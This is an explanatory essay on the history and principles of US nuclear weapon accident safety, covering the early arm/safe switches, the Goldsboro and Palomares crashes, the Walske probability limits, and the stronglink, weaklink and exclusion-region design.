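# Stronglinks, weaklinks and exclusion regions in nuclear warhead safety, and whether software can have an equivalent

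## Sealed weapons, accidents and the failure of the early safety switches

Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS) is the approach US engineers use to keep a nuclear weapon from detonating in an accident. Sandia National Laboratories, which provides the arming, firing and safety systems of US weapons, developed it from 1968 onwards. The parts needed for detonation sit behind a barrier that blocks energy. Gates in the barrier open only to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce, and at least one vital part fails permanently before the barrier can give way. These protections rely on metal walls, moving parts and materials with known melting points, so it is hard to say in advance whether software could have an equivalent.

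Sandia's engineers came to this approach after an earlier one failed. From the late 1950s, the United States kept fully assembled weapons on alert, with a few electrical switches between the power supply and the explosive. Several aircraft crashes, and then a series of laboratory burn tests, showed that those switches gave little assurance of safety.

In a nuclear weapon, the firing set stores electrical energy and sends it to the detonators, which set off a shell of chemical high explosive. The shell compresses the nuclear material inside it, which then produces the nuclear explosion.

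In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, William Stevens (2001), who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department from 1968, uses a plumbing analogy to compare how conventional bombs and the first atomic bombs were kept safe. Makers of conventional bombs interrupt the path to the explosion itself, like a plumber who leaves two pipes unjoined until someone wants water. The designers of the first atomic bombs chose electrical detonation and put the interruption in the power supply, which is like joining the pipes and relying entirely on a shut valve to hold back the water.

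### From capsules to sealed pits

With the first nuclear weapons, crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and put it into the bomb only at the last moment, often in the bomb bay on the way to the target. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in detonation safety, because no nuclear weapon existed until someone assembled it. When a bomber carrying a bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, the nuclear material was separate from the bomb body, so there was no danger of a nuclear detonation. High explosive did go off in several accidents while capsules were in use, but according to Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, any contamination stayed in the immediate area.

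The power source was usually missing as well. The wet-cell batteries of the early 1950s lasted less than a month after installation, so crews fitted them only when preparing a weapon for a strike.

Even then, people who knew the wiring well could misjudge what it would do. As an army officer in 1952 or 1953, Stevens watched an exercise on a training model with inert explosive. A technician saw a reading that meant battery power had arrived too early, and he pulled out the arming plug to make the weapon safe. The detonators fired because pulling the plug had removed a voltage that kept a vacuum tube in the firing circuit from conducting. In a real weapon, Stevens writes, the explosion would certainly have killed the crew.

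Sealed-pit weapons replaced capsule designs during the Cold War because planners feared an attack that would leave no time to assemble weapons, and because nobody can insert a capsule into a warhead in flight on a missile. In a sealed-pit weapon, the factory builds in the nuclear material, surrounded by the high explosive. The design also reduced workers' exposure to radiation and made the material easier to track. Production of the first US sealed-pit warhead began in 1957.

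That warhead also had thermal batteries, dry packages that stay inert for years and deliver power almost immediately after an electrical pulse. Sandia's engineers spoke of a "wooden bomb", one that troops could in principle store with no more care than a piece of wood. This was very convenient, but it also meant that a weapon in the stockpile always contained everything it needed to explode.

A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it to, and must never detonate otherwise. Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, uses the usual name for this, the "always/never" problem. The two requirements conflict because every switch added for safety is one more part that could stick and turn an ordered strike into a dud, an objection that the military services raised for decades. Capsules had helped to meet the "never" requirement but slowed the services down. Sealed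 pits removed that delay, which helped with "always", but left the switches to meet the "never" requirement.

Officials were confident in the switches. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (National Security Archive, 2014) includes documents in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor" in 1958. An officer briefing President Eisenhower that August told him that the probability "approaches zero". Sandia's specialists were more careful. A 1959 study, apparently by the physicist Carl Carlson, put the risk of a spontaneous detonation, excluding human error, at one in a hundred million, but it also described nuclear safety as a matter of "playing percentages", in which a useful weapon could not be absolutely safe.

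### What the switches responded to

The principal safeguard was the ready/safe switch, also known as the arm/safe switch. It was a small electric motor attached to sets of contacts. When the contacts were apart, an air gap kept power from flowing towards the firing set. To arm the weapon, a crew member used a control box in the aircraft to send 28 volts of direct current to the motor, which turned the contacts until they met.

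The other safeguard was the environmental sensing device, a switch that closed when it detected a condition of delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile or the air pressure at a certain altitude. Don Cotter, a Sandia engineer, seems to have been the first to ask for one, in 1955. He wanted a switch that would let power from the low-voltage batteries start the high-voltage ones only after it sensed that the weapon was on its way to a target.

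Sandia's engineers disagreed about how many switches were enough. Cotter wanted one ready/safe switch on the low-voltage side and another on the high-voltage side. Lee Hollingsworth, who led other bomb projects, thought the low-voltage switch was sufficient. Their coordinating group never settled the question, and weapons of both kinds entered the stockpile. When a high-voltage switch had problems during development, the vice president in charge told the engineer, Del Olson, that a delay was unacceptable. Stevens interprets this as a willingness to sacrifice some safety to stay on schedule. Olson's team fixed the fault in time.

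In these devices, the 28-volt signal was meant to show that the crew had decided to arm the weapon, and the acceleration or pressure was meant to show that a real attack was under way, but both could occur for other reasons. Aircraft already carried 28-volt power, so a loose or crushed wire could apply it to the switch's terminals. A crew member could also arm the switch by bumping the control or, as Weaver notes, by playing with it out of boredom. A bomb falling from an aircraft that had broken up could produce the same sensor readings as one the crew had released. Plummer and Greenwood conclude that accidents frequently mimic the way a weapon is delivered.

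### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber was flying airborne alert, the practice of keeping loaded bombers in the air around the clock, when fuel began to leak from its right wing. The crew headed for Seymour Johnson Air Force Base, near Goldsboro, North Carolina, but the aircraft broke up at about 9,000 feet. Five of the eight men aboard survived, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell from the wreckage. Crew members reported that when they bailed out, all the switches were in the safe position.

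Sandia's *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961), now declassified, describes what happened to each bomb separately. Other accounts often confuse the two.

One bomb landed by parachute and stood upright with its nose about 18 inches into the soil. The breakup had pulled out its safing pins and arming rods, as a deliberate release would have done. The arming sequence then ran by itself. A generator operated, the low-voltage battery fired, the timer ran to its end, the barometric contacts closed and the high-voltage battery fired. The arm/safe switch was still on "safe", and the investigators credited it with preventing a detonation.

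The other bomb fell free, broke apart and buried itself in the ground. Its timer had run for only 12 to 15 seconds, too short to fire the high-voltage battery, but the indicator on its arm/safe switch read ARM. When engineers examined the switch, they found severe internal damage and every sign that the contacts had never moved to the armed position. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Sandia's later analysis, the crash had turned the indicator drum and also damaged the contacts that a detonation would have required. This bomb was therefore not close to detonating, and the dangerous one was the bomb that landed almost intact.

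Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, wrote about the accident in an internal memo of October 1969, which became public in 2013. He counted four safety mechanisms. Two were "not effective in the air", according to the memo as quoted in Bateman's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"*, and a third failed during the fall. Only the fourth remained, which Jones called a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". He concluded that this model of bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert.

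Robert McNamara, who had commented on the accident as Secretary of Defense in the 1960s, gave a different count in 1983, saying that the bomb had gone through six of the seven steps to detonation (WWNO, 2013). He and Jones were probably dividing the same sequence differently, and on either count one step remained. The 1961 investigators listed a high-voltage safing switch that was also on "safe", so slightly more may have been preventing detonation than Jones allowed, but they credited the low-voltage switch alone.

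A speaker in a Sandia film, transcribed in Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *final switch goldsboro 1961* (2013), mentions "some 30-some incidents" in which this kind of switch had operated inadvertently. Jones also knew of weapons that had flown with the switch enabled because of shorted wires or human error.

Jones made a stronger case than the investigators of 1961, who wrote that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally, implying more or less that the bomb had worked as its designers intended. The switch held because no stray 28 volts reached its motor while the aircraft was breaking up, and nothing in its design ensured that. The other safeguards were hardly independent of one another, since the breakup triggered them all.

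The official response was narrow. Sandia was already working on a modification to remove the lanyards that pulled out the safing pins, and the Air Force took bombs of this type off deployment until it had made the change. In October 1961 the weapons laboratories also issued a joint statement on safety, for which Olson wrote six principles. He asked for several components between the energy sources and the critical parts, each responding to a different and independent condition, and for any failure to leave the weapon safe. These principles contained much of ENDS in outline, but Stevens judges that weapon designers took another six years to fully appreciate the threat from accidents.

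### Bunker Hill, Palomares and Thule

On 8 December 1964 a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy runway at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana and caught fire. Parts of the weapons burned, and the contamination stayed near the aircraft. Wolfgang points out that the weapons were extremely cold and then intensely hot in the same accident, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Engineers can design against cold and against fire, but the list of possible combinations has no obvious end. Wolfgang therefore argues for designing safety into a weapon systematically, without relying on a list of particular environments. That lesson looks clearer now than it did then, as Stevens recalls no particular concern among Sandia's weapon developers after the accident.

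On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain, and both aircraft crashed. Searchers recovered one of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs on land and, in April, another from the sea. The high explosive in the other two detonated when they hit the ground and scattered radioactive material. The United States shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation home for storage. In 1958, when sealed pits were new, such an outcome had been the subject of a warning by Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the weapons programme.

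At Palomares, the impact set off the explosive directly, without a signal from the firing set, so no switch could have prevented the explosion or the scattering of plutonium over farmland. There was no nuclear detonation. To protect against one in this kind of accident, designers arrange the explosive and the nuclear material so that an explosion starting at one point should produce almost no nuclear yield. Electrical safety devices exist to prevent the other case, in which the detonators fire as they would in an attack.

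Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice some seven miles from the runway at Thule in Greenland. It too carried four weapons, and the crash and fire destroyed them all. Crews spent four months removing some 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris. The day after the crash, the Air Force ended airborne alert, the way of keeping weapons ready that most exposed them to accidents. Weapons could still be caught in fires, because they were still kept on alert aircraft on the ground and still transported, and Thule had shown that one fire could reach every weapon aboard. Nobody at Sandia had properly studied how the weapons' electrical parts would behave as they burned.

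### What fire did to circuit boards

Sandia set up a nuclear safety department, managed by Stevens, in July 1968, a few months after the Defense Department set numerical limits on the probability of accidental detonation. Stan Spray, who had worked on bomb electrical systems for years, led the division assigned to find a better way to design for safety.

The existing method relied on fault trees. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event, here a detonation, and traces back the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analyst assigns a probability to each failure and combines the probabilities. Stevens had seen analyses that put the chance of a detonation at one in ten billion or less, though no accident data could support such figures.

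His staff tried the method on something simpler. They drew up the wiring of an imaginary electric stove, with switching functions roughly like those of an early weapon, and analyzed it on Sandia's fastest scientific computer. The preliminary results pointed to far more potential failure paths than anyone could examine, so there was no hope of using the method on a weapon in a fire.

A more serious problem was that the probabilities relied on assumptions about burning hardware. Plummer and Greenwood give two examples. Analysts assumed that solder would melt in a fire and leave an open circuit, so that power could not pass. They also assumed that a fault to ground, meaning a current escaping to the weapon's common electrical return, would "dud" the system. Both assumptions implied that fire would make the weapon safer. Some of the assumptions behind the probabilities had no technical basis.

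So Spray's division and Sandia's materials groups ran heating tests. Between 1969 and 1971 they worked mainly on bare materials, such as the plastic coating of copper wires. In 1971 and 1972 they went on to test circuit boards embedded in protective plastic, as they would be in a weapon. The plastic normally insulates circuits from each other, but when heated without oxygen it decomposed permanently and its electrical resistance dropped steeply. By early 1972 Stevens's department had concluded that every embedding plastic tested had a range of temperatures and heating times in which short circuits between neighbouring conductors were to be expected, with current flowing through the plastic along paths that no circuit diagram showed.

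In one test relevant to the assumption about ground faults, the engineers sent a very high current through the ground circuit of a board of the type used in the W72, a warhead whose development had just finished. The fault caused charring and splashes of metal that connected circuits that should have stayed separate, instead of simply disabling the board. Sandia's managers urged stopping production and recalling the five or so units already built, and engineers added fuses to keep such currents from flowing.

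The department filled what Weaver calls a "burned board room" with this evidence and took Sandia's managers and visiting defence officials through it. Visitors could see that wires from opposite sides of a warhead might end up touching, and that an impact or a stray signal could force a switch closed. The exhibits undermined the probabilities that analysts had already written down, but nobody could use them to calculate a probability of detonation, and they do not show that any weapon in service would have detonated in a fire. Plummer and Greenwood observe that engineers had mistakenly expected the accident itself to make a safety device out of charred insulation and melted solder.

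The dates Stevens gives suggest that the new design philosophy came before some of these findings, although Weaver presents it as their product. Spray's division had the basic idea by mid-1969 and published it inside Sandia by the spring of 1970, before the tests on embedded boards began. Early results on bare materials may have prompted the idea, along with the despair over fault trees. The burned boards probably did more to persuade other people than to prompt the idea.

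Engineers decided to build a few parts whose behaviour in a fire they could predict, rather than try to predict the behaviour of the whole weapon. The parts critical to detonation go into an exclusion region, the volume inside a barrier that keeps out any energy able to set them off. The weapon must still work when ordered, so the barrier has a gate called the stronglink, a rugged mechanical device that blocks energy until it receives a unique signal. This signal is a fixed pattern of events designed so that, unlike plain 28-volt power, it is very unlikely to arise from stray voltages, broken wires or other effects of an accident. A hot enough fire will eventually destroy both the barrier and the stronglink. Engineers therefore place a weaklink inside the region, a part that is essential to detonation and fails irreversibly at a lower stress than they do. It may be a capacitor in the firing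 set whose materials melt early in a fuel fire, so that by the time stray energy can get through the barrier, the weapon can no longer use it to detonate.

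## Specifying the environments and the standard a weapon must meet

A weaklink must fail in a severe fire, but if it fails in ordinary storage or flight, the weapon will not work. Designers therefore need to know in which conditions a weapon has to work and in which it only has to stay safe. For each US weapon, two documents give them this information. The military characteristics (MCs) list what the Defense Department requires of the weapon, including its safety and reliability. The stockpile-to-target sequence (STS) describes the physical conditions the weapon may meet from storage through transport and loading to its target. According to *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), these requirements come from the military customer and are negotiated while the weapon is in development.

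### Normal and abnormal environments

A normal environment is one the military expects in storage, handling or use, and the weapon must be as reliable after it as before. An abnormal environment is one in which the military does not expect the weapon to stay fully reliable, but the weapon must stay safe.

The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* gives examples of normal and abnormal environments. Normal ones may include temperatures from minus 180 to plus 155 degrees Fahrenheit, a force of 10 g during a missile launch, and the jolt of a container falling two inches. Abnormal ones include aircraft and vehicle accidents, lightning strikes, shipboard fires, and hits by bullets or fragments. A missile launch is violent, but it counts as normal because a warhead must survive it to be of any use.

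Nobody plans to use a bomb that has been through a crash, so the military does not require it to work afterward. This made Sandia's approach possible. Donnell explains that the engineers realized they could assure safety if the weapon became unable to work at some severe level of stress. If the services had insisted on a usable weapon after a fire, the engineers could not have let any vital part melt, and safety would have depended on a barrier that survived every fire.

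The two requirements also call for different engineering, because reliability concerns what must work and safety concerns how things fail. The Department of Defense wants safety features to be mostly passive, because they have to protect the weapon in an accident even if no one is there to intervene.

### The limits Walske set in 1968

The numerical limits come from a letter of 14 March 1968 by Carl Walske, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, which represented the Defense Department in its dealings with the Atomic Energy Commission. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of an expert panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, reproduces the wording. The Walske criteria set these maximum probabilities for a premature nuclear detonation:

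- one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per bomb or warhead lifetime, in the normal environments described in the STS;
- one in a million (10⁻⁶) per exposure or accident, in the abnormal environments described in the STS.

Both limits apply before the weapon receives its prearm signal, without which the final steps of arming and firing cannot begin. For missile warheads, the limits apply until launch, and Wolfgang notes that the acceleration of the launch serves as the signal. The limits cover detonations caused by malfunctioning components while the weapon is receiving only specified signals, such as those for monitoring. They therefore do not cover a crew that sends the prearm signal by mistake. Separate standards require measures against inadvertent and deliberate arming.

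Stevens reproduces a third limit from the letter, for warheads only. Between launch and the final arming signal, the probability of detonation must not exceed one in 10,000. This is a minimum standard, and particular weapons might need additional requirements. The limit is presumably looser because a warhead is meant to prepare for detonation during flight.

For safety purposes, a nuclear detonation is a release of nuclear energy greater than that of four pounds of TNT. This threshold is far below the yield of any nuclear weapon, so an accident could breach the standard while releasing only a small fraction of the weapon's full yield.

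Walske set the same threshold for one-point safety in a memo of April 1968. If the high explosive starts to detonate at any one point, as it may when a bomb hits the ground, the probability of a nuclear yield above four pounds must not exceed one in a million. He also required this safety to be inherent in the nuclear design, so designers could not obtain it by adding a safing device.

In a working paper on abnormal environments, Sandia Laboratories (1972) proposed making the electrical parts about as safe as the assembly of explosive and nuclear material, since the whole weapon can be no safer than that assembly inherently is. If the explosive alone could produce a yield once in a million accidents, even a switch that failed only once in a trillion could not make the weapon safer than that.

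### One in a million of what?

Before 1968, weapon designers already had a limit of one in a million on the probability of premature detonation, but nobody had stated whether it applied per weapon, per year or to the whole stockpile. Stevens gives a typical requirement, adapted from the one for the W66 antimissile warhead. The probability of a premature detonation from "random component failure" was not to exceed one in a million during storage, transport, handling and checks.

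Walske worried that a critic might apply the one-in-a-million figure to each of the country's roughly 10,000 weapons. The national risk would then be about one in a hundred, which no official could have defended. Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million for one weapon in one accident.

Walske suggested separate limits for accidents and for everyday operations, and the discussion settled on one in a billion per weapon for everyday operations. Across 10,000 weapons, this gives a risk of one in 100,000 over their lifetimes, which Stevens considers probably acceptable. That figure covers only normal environments. The risk from accidents depends on how many weapons are involved. If four weapons burned in one crash, each exactly at the accident limit of one in a million, the risk of a detonation would be at most four in a million.

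Agencies had also disagreed about whether to count the chance of the accident itself. Weaver describes some that assumed an accident had already happened, and others that included its probability in the calculation. The second method uses the product

P(detonation) = P(accident) × P(detonation, given the accident).

Walske's limit of one in a million applies to the chance that a bomb detonates if it is in an accident. Suppose a bomb has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in a serious crash during its lifetime. Under the limit, the chance that it is in a crash and detonates is at most one in a billion. If the limit applied to that combined chance instead, the bomb could have a one-in-a-thousand chance of detonating in the crash, which is a thousand times higher than Walske's limit allows.

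The stricter basis also has the advantage that it does not depend on how often accidents happen. Weapon designers do not control how often bombers fly or what the weather is like, and a calculation that relies on crashes being rare becomes wrong when the services change their operations. The stricter limit assumes that the accident has happened, so it still holds if accidents become ten times as common, although the national risk rises.

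Figures in studies from the 1950s were hard to compare because they lacked common units. Weaver cites a Defense Department study that assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum annual chance of an accidental explosion of one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. The second figure amounts to a chance of about 8 per cent over ten years.

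Another study put the probability at one in ten million for a given weapon over its lifetime in storage. But for weapons loaded onto aircraft, it put the probability of a detonation in each decade at one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100 per cent for an atomic bomb. These figures cover years, decades or lifetimes, and some are for one weapon while others are apparently for many, so none can be compared directly with Walske's limits. They do show that official estimates had included risks that nobody in authority would accept in 1968.

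Walske wrote that, based on informal discussions with the Commission and its laboratories, he did not expect the new standards to increase development time or costs. This was optimistic, because he had set the limits without saying how to meet them. According to Stevens, Sandia's managers discussed at length what the criteria meant and whether they were desirable, but left no record of their conclusions.

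### Why a list of accidents is not enough

The abnormal limit refers to environments described in the STS, so someone had to define them. Shortly before Walske sent his letter, Jack Howard, Sandia's vice president for weapon development, had assigned the engineer Tom Brumleve to decide how much effort to put into defining abnormal environments. Parker Jones, who later wrote the memo on Goldsboro, helped him. This led to a task group and, about two years later, the report *Accident Environments*.

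The main hazards to a weapon are fire from aircraft fuel or missile propellant, crushing by wreckage, puncture by a bullet or fragment, high-speed impact with the ground, lightning, immersion in water, and stray power from a damaged aircraft or a fallen power line.

Each of these hazards varies in intensity, duration and direction, and one accident can include several. Donnell concludes from past accidents that designers should assume the hazards occur together, or one after another in the worst possible order. Even ignoring intensity, seven hazards can occur in 127 combinations. If each occurs at most once and the order matters, there are 13,699 possible sequences.

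The order of events matters. If a crash tears a metal barrier and power from a broken cable then reaches it, the current may get through. If the same current arrives and stops before the crash, the intact barrier keeps it out. Analysts who studied the crash and the current separately would miss this difference.

Engineers also cannot test only the most extreme environment and assume that milder ones are safer. In a diagram dividing environments into normal, abnormal and incredible, Sandia National Laboratories warns that a very severe environment "is not necessarily the most hazardous". An intense fire may quickly destroy the parts needed for a detonation, whereas a smaller one might damage a safety switch and leave those parts working.

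The 1972 working paper had already covered much of this. It listed fire, crushing, severe shock, lightning, flooding and fragments as examples from recent requirements. It also said that accident conditions were difficult to define precisely, and that verifying safety under every set of conditions might take many analyses and tests.

### Unknown is not the same as random

Some failures are random in the statistical sense, and the old phrase "random component failure" fits them. If a factory makes 100,000 identical switches and ten fail in ordinary use, the next 100,000 will probably fail at a similar rate, as long as their manufacture and use do not change. An engineer does not know which switches will fail but can estimate how many.

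Accident damage is different because crashes do not happen in large numbers under constant conditions, and the path of a current through charred plastic can depend on details that nobody could predict or would think to record. Weaver reports that Sandia's safety department considered the range of possible accidents too vast, and the behaviour of the existing safety components across all of them "essentially unknowable". Anyone who assigned a probability to that behaviour would be presenting a guess as a measured rate.

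Past accidents provide little evidence of whether a weapon meets the standard. Donnell counts 32 in which the high explosive detonated or burned or there was radioactive contamination, and none produced any nuclear yield. Even if all 32 had been comparable trials of the same weapon, that record would show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of a nuclear yield was below about 9 per cent per accident. The accidents were not comparable, and some involved early weapons without their nuclear capsules.

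Sandia's engineers therefore chose to make safety depend as little as possible on which accident occurs. The 1972 working paper favoured designs that reduced the need to define accidents precisely.

Donnell calls the resulting requirement "assured safety". A weapon must be safe in any accident, including those its designers did not consider. It meets the requirement as long as the isolation holds, or if a vital part has failed irreversibly by the time the isolation fails.

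Engineers applying this rule no longer need to predict the course of a fire. They rely instead on a melting point, which they can measure. Suppose, using invented figures, that the weaklink fails permanently at 200 degrees and the barrier and stronglinks hold until 600. If the parts heat up together, the weaklink fails first in both a fast fire and a slow one, though making them heat up together is a design problem in itself. The same order holds for a bomb that starts out frozen, like those at Bunker Hill.

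Designers still need the STS because it specifies what the weaklink must withstand in normal use and provides a minimum set of accidents to check the design against.

### Environments missing from the specification

Walske's limit covers only the abnormal environments described in the STS, so a weapon could meet it and still be dangerous in an environment that nobody had described. The current wording refers to any "credible" accident or exposure, and somebody must judge which ones are credible.

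Such omissions had already happened. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* says that the military specified most older air-delivered weapons for long storage in igloos (earth-covered bunkers at weapons depots) and brief periods of transport. In the early 1960s the services began keeping such weapons on widespread ground and air alert. The STSs for new weapons took account of this only gradually, starting in 1968. So for years the specifications largely overlooked the practice that led to the accidents at Palomares and Thule.

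The numerical standards also have gaps. In 1990 the House panel found no quantitative limit on the dispersal of plutonium. One-point safety covers an explosion that starts at one place. Donnell writes that, as of 2011, designers also had to evaluate accidents that set off the explosive at several points, but had no design requirement to meet for them.

Sandia answers the objection by arguing that a weapon designed to principles does not depend on the list being complete. Wolfgang writes only that such a weapon "may" protect against accidents its engineers have not thought of. The argument is convincing when the unforeseen accident is a new combination of heat, force and electricity, because designers can know how the barrier and the weaklink respond to these. It is less convincing when an environment affects the weapon in a way they never considered, because they would have no basis for saying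 which part fails first. The argument also supports only a judgement that the weapon will fail safely, not a calculated probability of one in a million.

In addition to principles, the House panel called for fault trees that included all threatening environments, although Sandia had found two decades earlier that such analyses quickly became unmanageable. Donnell describes a more modest use for fault trees, to identify the parts that need the strictest control in design and manufacture. The panel also recommended "red teams", independent of the designers, to search for dangers that others had overlooked, and it wanted those who claimed that a weapon was safe to bear the burden of proof in any dispute.

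## Enclosing the critical parts in an exclusion region

Isolation starts from a list of the parts a weapon needs in order to detonate. Sandia's engineers could make this list even though they could not list every accident. Donnell calls a part detonation-critical if a nuclear detonation becomes impossible once the part stops working. He defines isolation as the predictable separation of such parts from compatible energy, which is energy of a kind and strength that could make them function.

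Energy that operates one part may have no effect on another. The 28 volts of an aircraft's power supply were compatible with an early ready/safe switch because they could turn its motor. Traditional electrical detonators need thousands of volts, according to Grant (2021) in *A laser focus on safety*, an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, so aircraft power could not fire them directly. A designer has to work out which energy is compatible with each part before deciding what a barrier must keep out.

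### Working outwards from the explosive

*Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) describes how Sandia's safety assessors do this, using a method they call "inside out". They begin with the simplest arrangement of parts that could cause the harm. They list the kinds of energy that could set it off, the sources of that energy, the paths it could take and any information that could contribute. Then they add one more design feature and go through the list again, until they have covered the whole weapon.

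Assessors start with the simplest arrangement in a nuclear weapon, the high explosive around the nuclear material. Heat or a violent impact could set off the explosive directly, with the detonators playing little or no part, which Brewer calls a "back door" scenario. When the assessors add the detonators and their cables, electricity from an outside source such as lightning could also set off the explosive, through what Brewer calls the "side door". When they add the part of the firing set that stores energy for the detonators, an accident could also charge that part and release the energy as if the weapon were being used in an attack. Brewer calls this the "front door".

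The designer then draws the closed boundary of the exclusion region around the critical parts. The boundary need not follow the weapon's outer case or any one component's housing. In the first weapons with stronglinks, electrical energy passed through the gates to charge a capacitor in the firing set, so the capacitor was inside the region and the supply that charged it was outside. With the boundary there, the region should contain no electrical energy capable of firing the detonators until the gates open.

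The region contains the explosive's chemical energy, which no barrier can separate from the explosive. Plummer and Greenwood therefore define the barrier's task as blocking every form of energy at levels that could cause a nuclear yield above the four-pound threshold. If an impact sets off the explosive directly, as at Palomares, one-point safety has to limit the yield. Most of the published work on the barrier concerns electricity.

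### What the barrier has to keep out

A closed metal enclosure works as a Faraday cage. When an outside electric field reaches it, charges in the metal move until they cancel the field within, and the current from a lightning strike flows mainly along the outer surface. Electrical insulation and air gaps keep the parts inside from touching the metal and prevent sparks from jumping to them. Thermal protection slows the flow of heat but cannot stop it in a long fire, so safety then depends on the weaklink.

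No barrier is complete even before it is damaged. Donnell writes that there is always some leakage, and that the energy the critical parts respond to determines how much leakage is acceptable. The designer's requirement is thus a comparison:

energy reaching a part < energy that could make the part work.

The estimates of how much energy can enter the region and how much the parts need to operate both require a margin, because an accident may be harsher than the tests and the parts may vary. A designer can increase the margin by blocking more energy or by choosing parts that need more energy to operate.

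Lightning is a severe test of the enclosure. A flash consists of several return strokes, which are large, brief pulses of current, and a much smaller continuing current that flows for longer between them. The continuing current can melt a hole in thin metal, and the next return stroke can then send energy through the hole.

In *Measured Responses of Internal Enclosures and Cables Due to Burnthrough Penetration*, Schnetzer, Fisher and Dinallo (1994) used Sandia's lightning simulator to measure what gets inside a weapon's case when lightning burns through it. They closed the end of an aluminium cylinder with a plate 0.047 inches (about 1.2 mm) thick to represent the case. Behind the plate they mounted either a metal cylinder, to represent a component such as the firing set's housing, or a length of flat detonator cable. They arranged the arc so that it would always burn through, because they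 were studying what happens after the barrier fails. The simulator's continuing current could start at up to 700 amperes, about as severe as in the worst one per cent of natural flashes.

The result depended on whether the inner part was electrically connected to the case. When it was not, the voltage reached at most 126 volts on the metal cylinder and 46 volts on the cable, which the experimenters judged well below any level that would threaten nuclear safety. When it was connected, it became a path for the continuing current, and they measured up to 300 amperes in the cylinder and 69 in the cable. So a hole in the metal did comparatively little harm as long as the insulation behind it held.

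The tests also produced a mechanical effect that the experimenters had not set out to study, and that a designer considering only voltages and currents would have missed. A second return stroke heated the air trapped behind the plate so quickly that the plate bulged outwards. The experimenters thought a force of this size could conceivably damage internal parts sensitive to shock.

Eighteen years later, Warne, Jorgenson and colleagues repeated and extended some of these experiments in *Protection Characteristics of a Faraday Cage Compromised by Lightning Burnthrough* (2012). They studied four ways for energy to pass through the hole: electric fields, magnetic fields, conduction through hot ionized gas, and a spark. They found voltages of several hundred volts, well above the earlier maximum.

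The 1994 tests were meant partly to find practical upper limits, so the later result is a reason for caution about relying on limits found by experiment. Several hundred volts is still less than the thousands that Grant gives for traditional detonators, but the comparison is rough because the current and its duration also matter. Lightning tests can show that a design has a margin only under the conditions tested, which may not include the worst ones.

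Stray power is usually much weaker than lightning, but it is more common and can last longer. It may come from the weapon's own batteries, a damaged aircraft or a piece of test equipment. An intact metal wall with insulation behind it will keep such power out, but a wire that passes through the wall may carry it in.

### Openings in the barrier

Plummer and Greenwood point out that a perfect barrier would make a weapon perfectly safe but also useless, because some energy has to enter the exclusion region to start a detonation. The stronglink therefore has to form part of the barrier when closed and let energy through when open.

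If the wall around the region is sound, safety depends on the openings in it. For each opening, the designer has to know what energy could come through, whether that energy is compatible with anything inside, and what keeps it out until someone orders an attack. This applies to cables and joints in the metal as much as to the gate.

The detonator cables show why. They run from the firing set to the detonators, crossing the barrier around the nuclear explosive package, the assembly of explosive and nuclear material. If all the gates are in the firing set, electrical energy that gets onto an exposed cable can reach the detonators without passing through a gate, which is Brewer's side door. A stronger gate would not prevent this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gate lets energy through once in a million accidents, but that damaged cables pick up enough energy to fire the detonators once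 in a thousand. The detonators would then be about a thousand times more likely to fire in an accident than we would calculate from the gate alone.

Engineers described several hypothetical accidents that would expose the cables. In response, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed a stronglink for the detonator, at the far end of the cables. This stronglink stays in place even if a crash tears the firing set away from the explosive package.

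The cables remain a concern in current policy. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved in August, has a primary aim of protecting the main high explosive from environments that could set it off, explicitly including those to which the detonator cables are exposed.

### What the analyst can leave out

Enclosing the critical parts makes the analysis much smaller. Suppose that after an accident, each of 30 parts outside the barrier could either pass power or block it. There would be 2³⁰ possible combinations, or more than a billion, without counting the different orders in which the parts could fail.

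With an exclusion region, the analyst does not have to work out which combination occurs or predict how burned boards and crossed wires will behave. Plummer and Greenwood write that the weapon stays safe even if premature signals appear at the input of the region. The analyst can assume that power has reached every wire outside the barrier and ask only whether any of it can get in.

The parts outside the barrier still matter, because they can supply energy and their wreckage can crush or puncture it. The designer has to know how strong these effects might be, but no longer needs to know exactly which wires touched. The analyst also has to find every path through the barrier, because a forgotten cable would expose the critical parts to the unpredictable ones outside. The enclosure replaces a very long list of failures with a shorter list of openings, which engineers can inspect and test at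 reasonable cost.

### When the barrier is open

Workers have to open the barrier to assemble, repair or dismantle a weapon. At some stages the gates may not be installed, or workers may have direct access to parts the gates normally protect. The inside-out method is useful here because analysts using it have already examined simpler arrangements of parts. Brewer recommends it for judging the safety of weapons left partly assembled by an accident or planned work.

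The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety Study Functional Area Qualification Standard* (2004) required people who review this work to be able to identify when assembly or disassembly breached a barrier, and when stronglinks were absent or could be bypassed. They also had to be able to identify the available energy sources, the effects of those sources on the weapon's components, and any available signals that could drive a stronglink's discriminator. The department has since replaced that edition.

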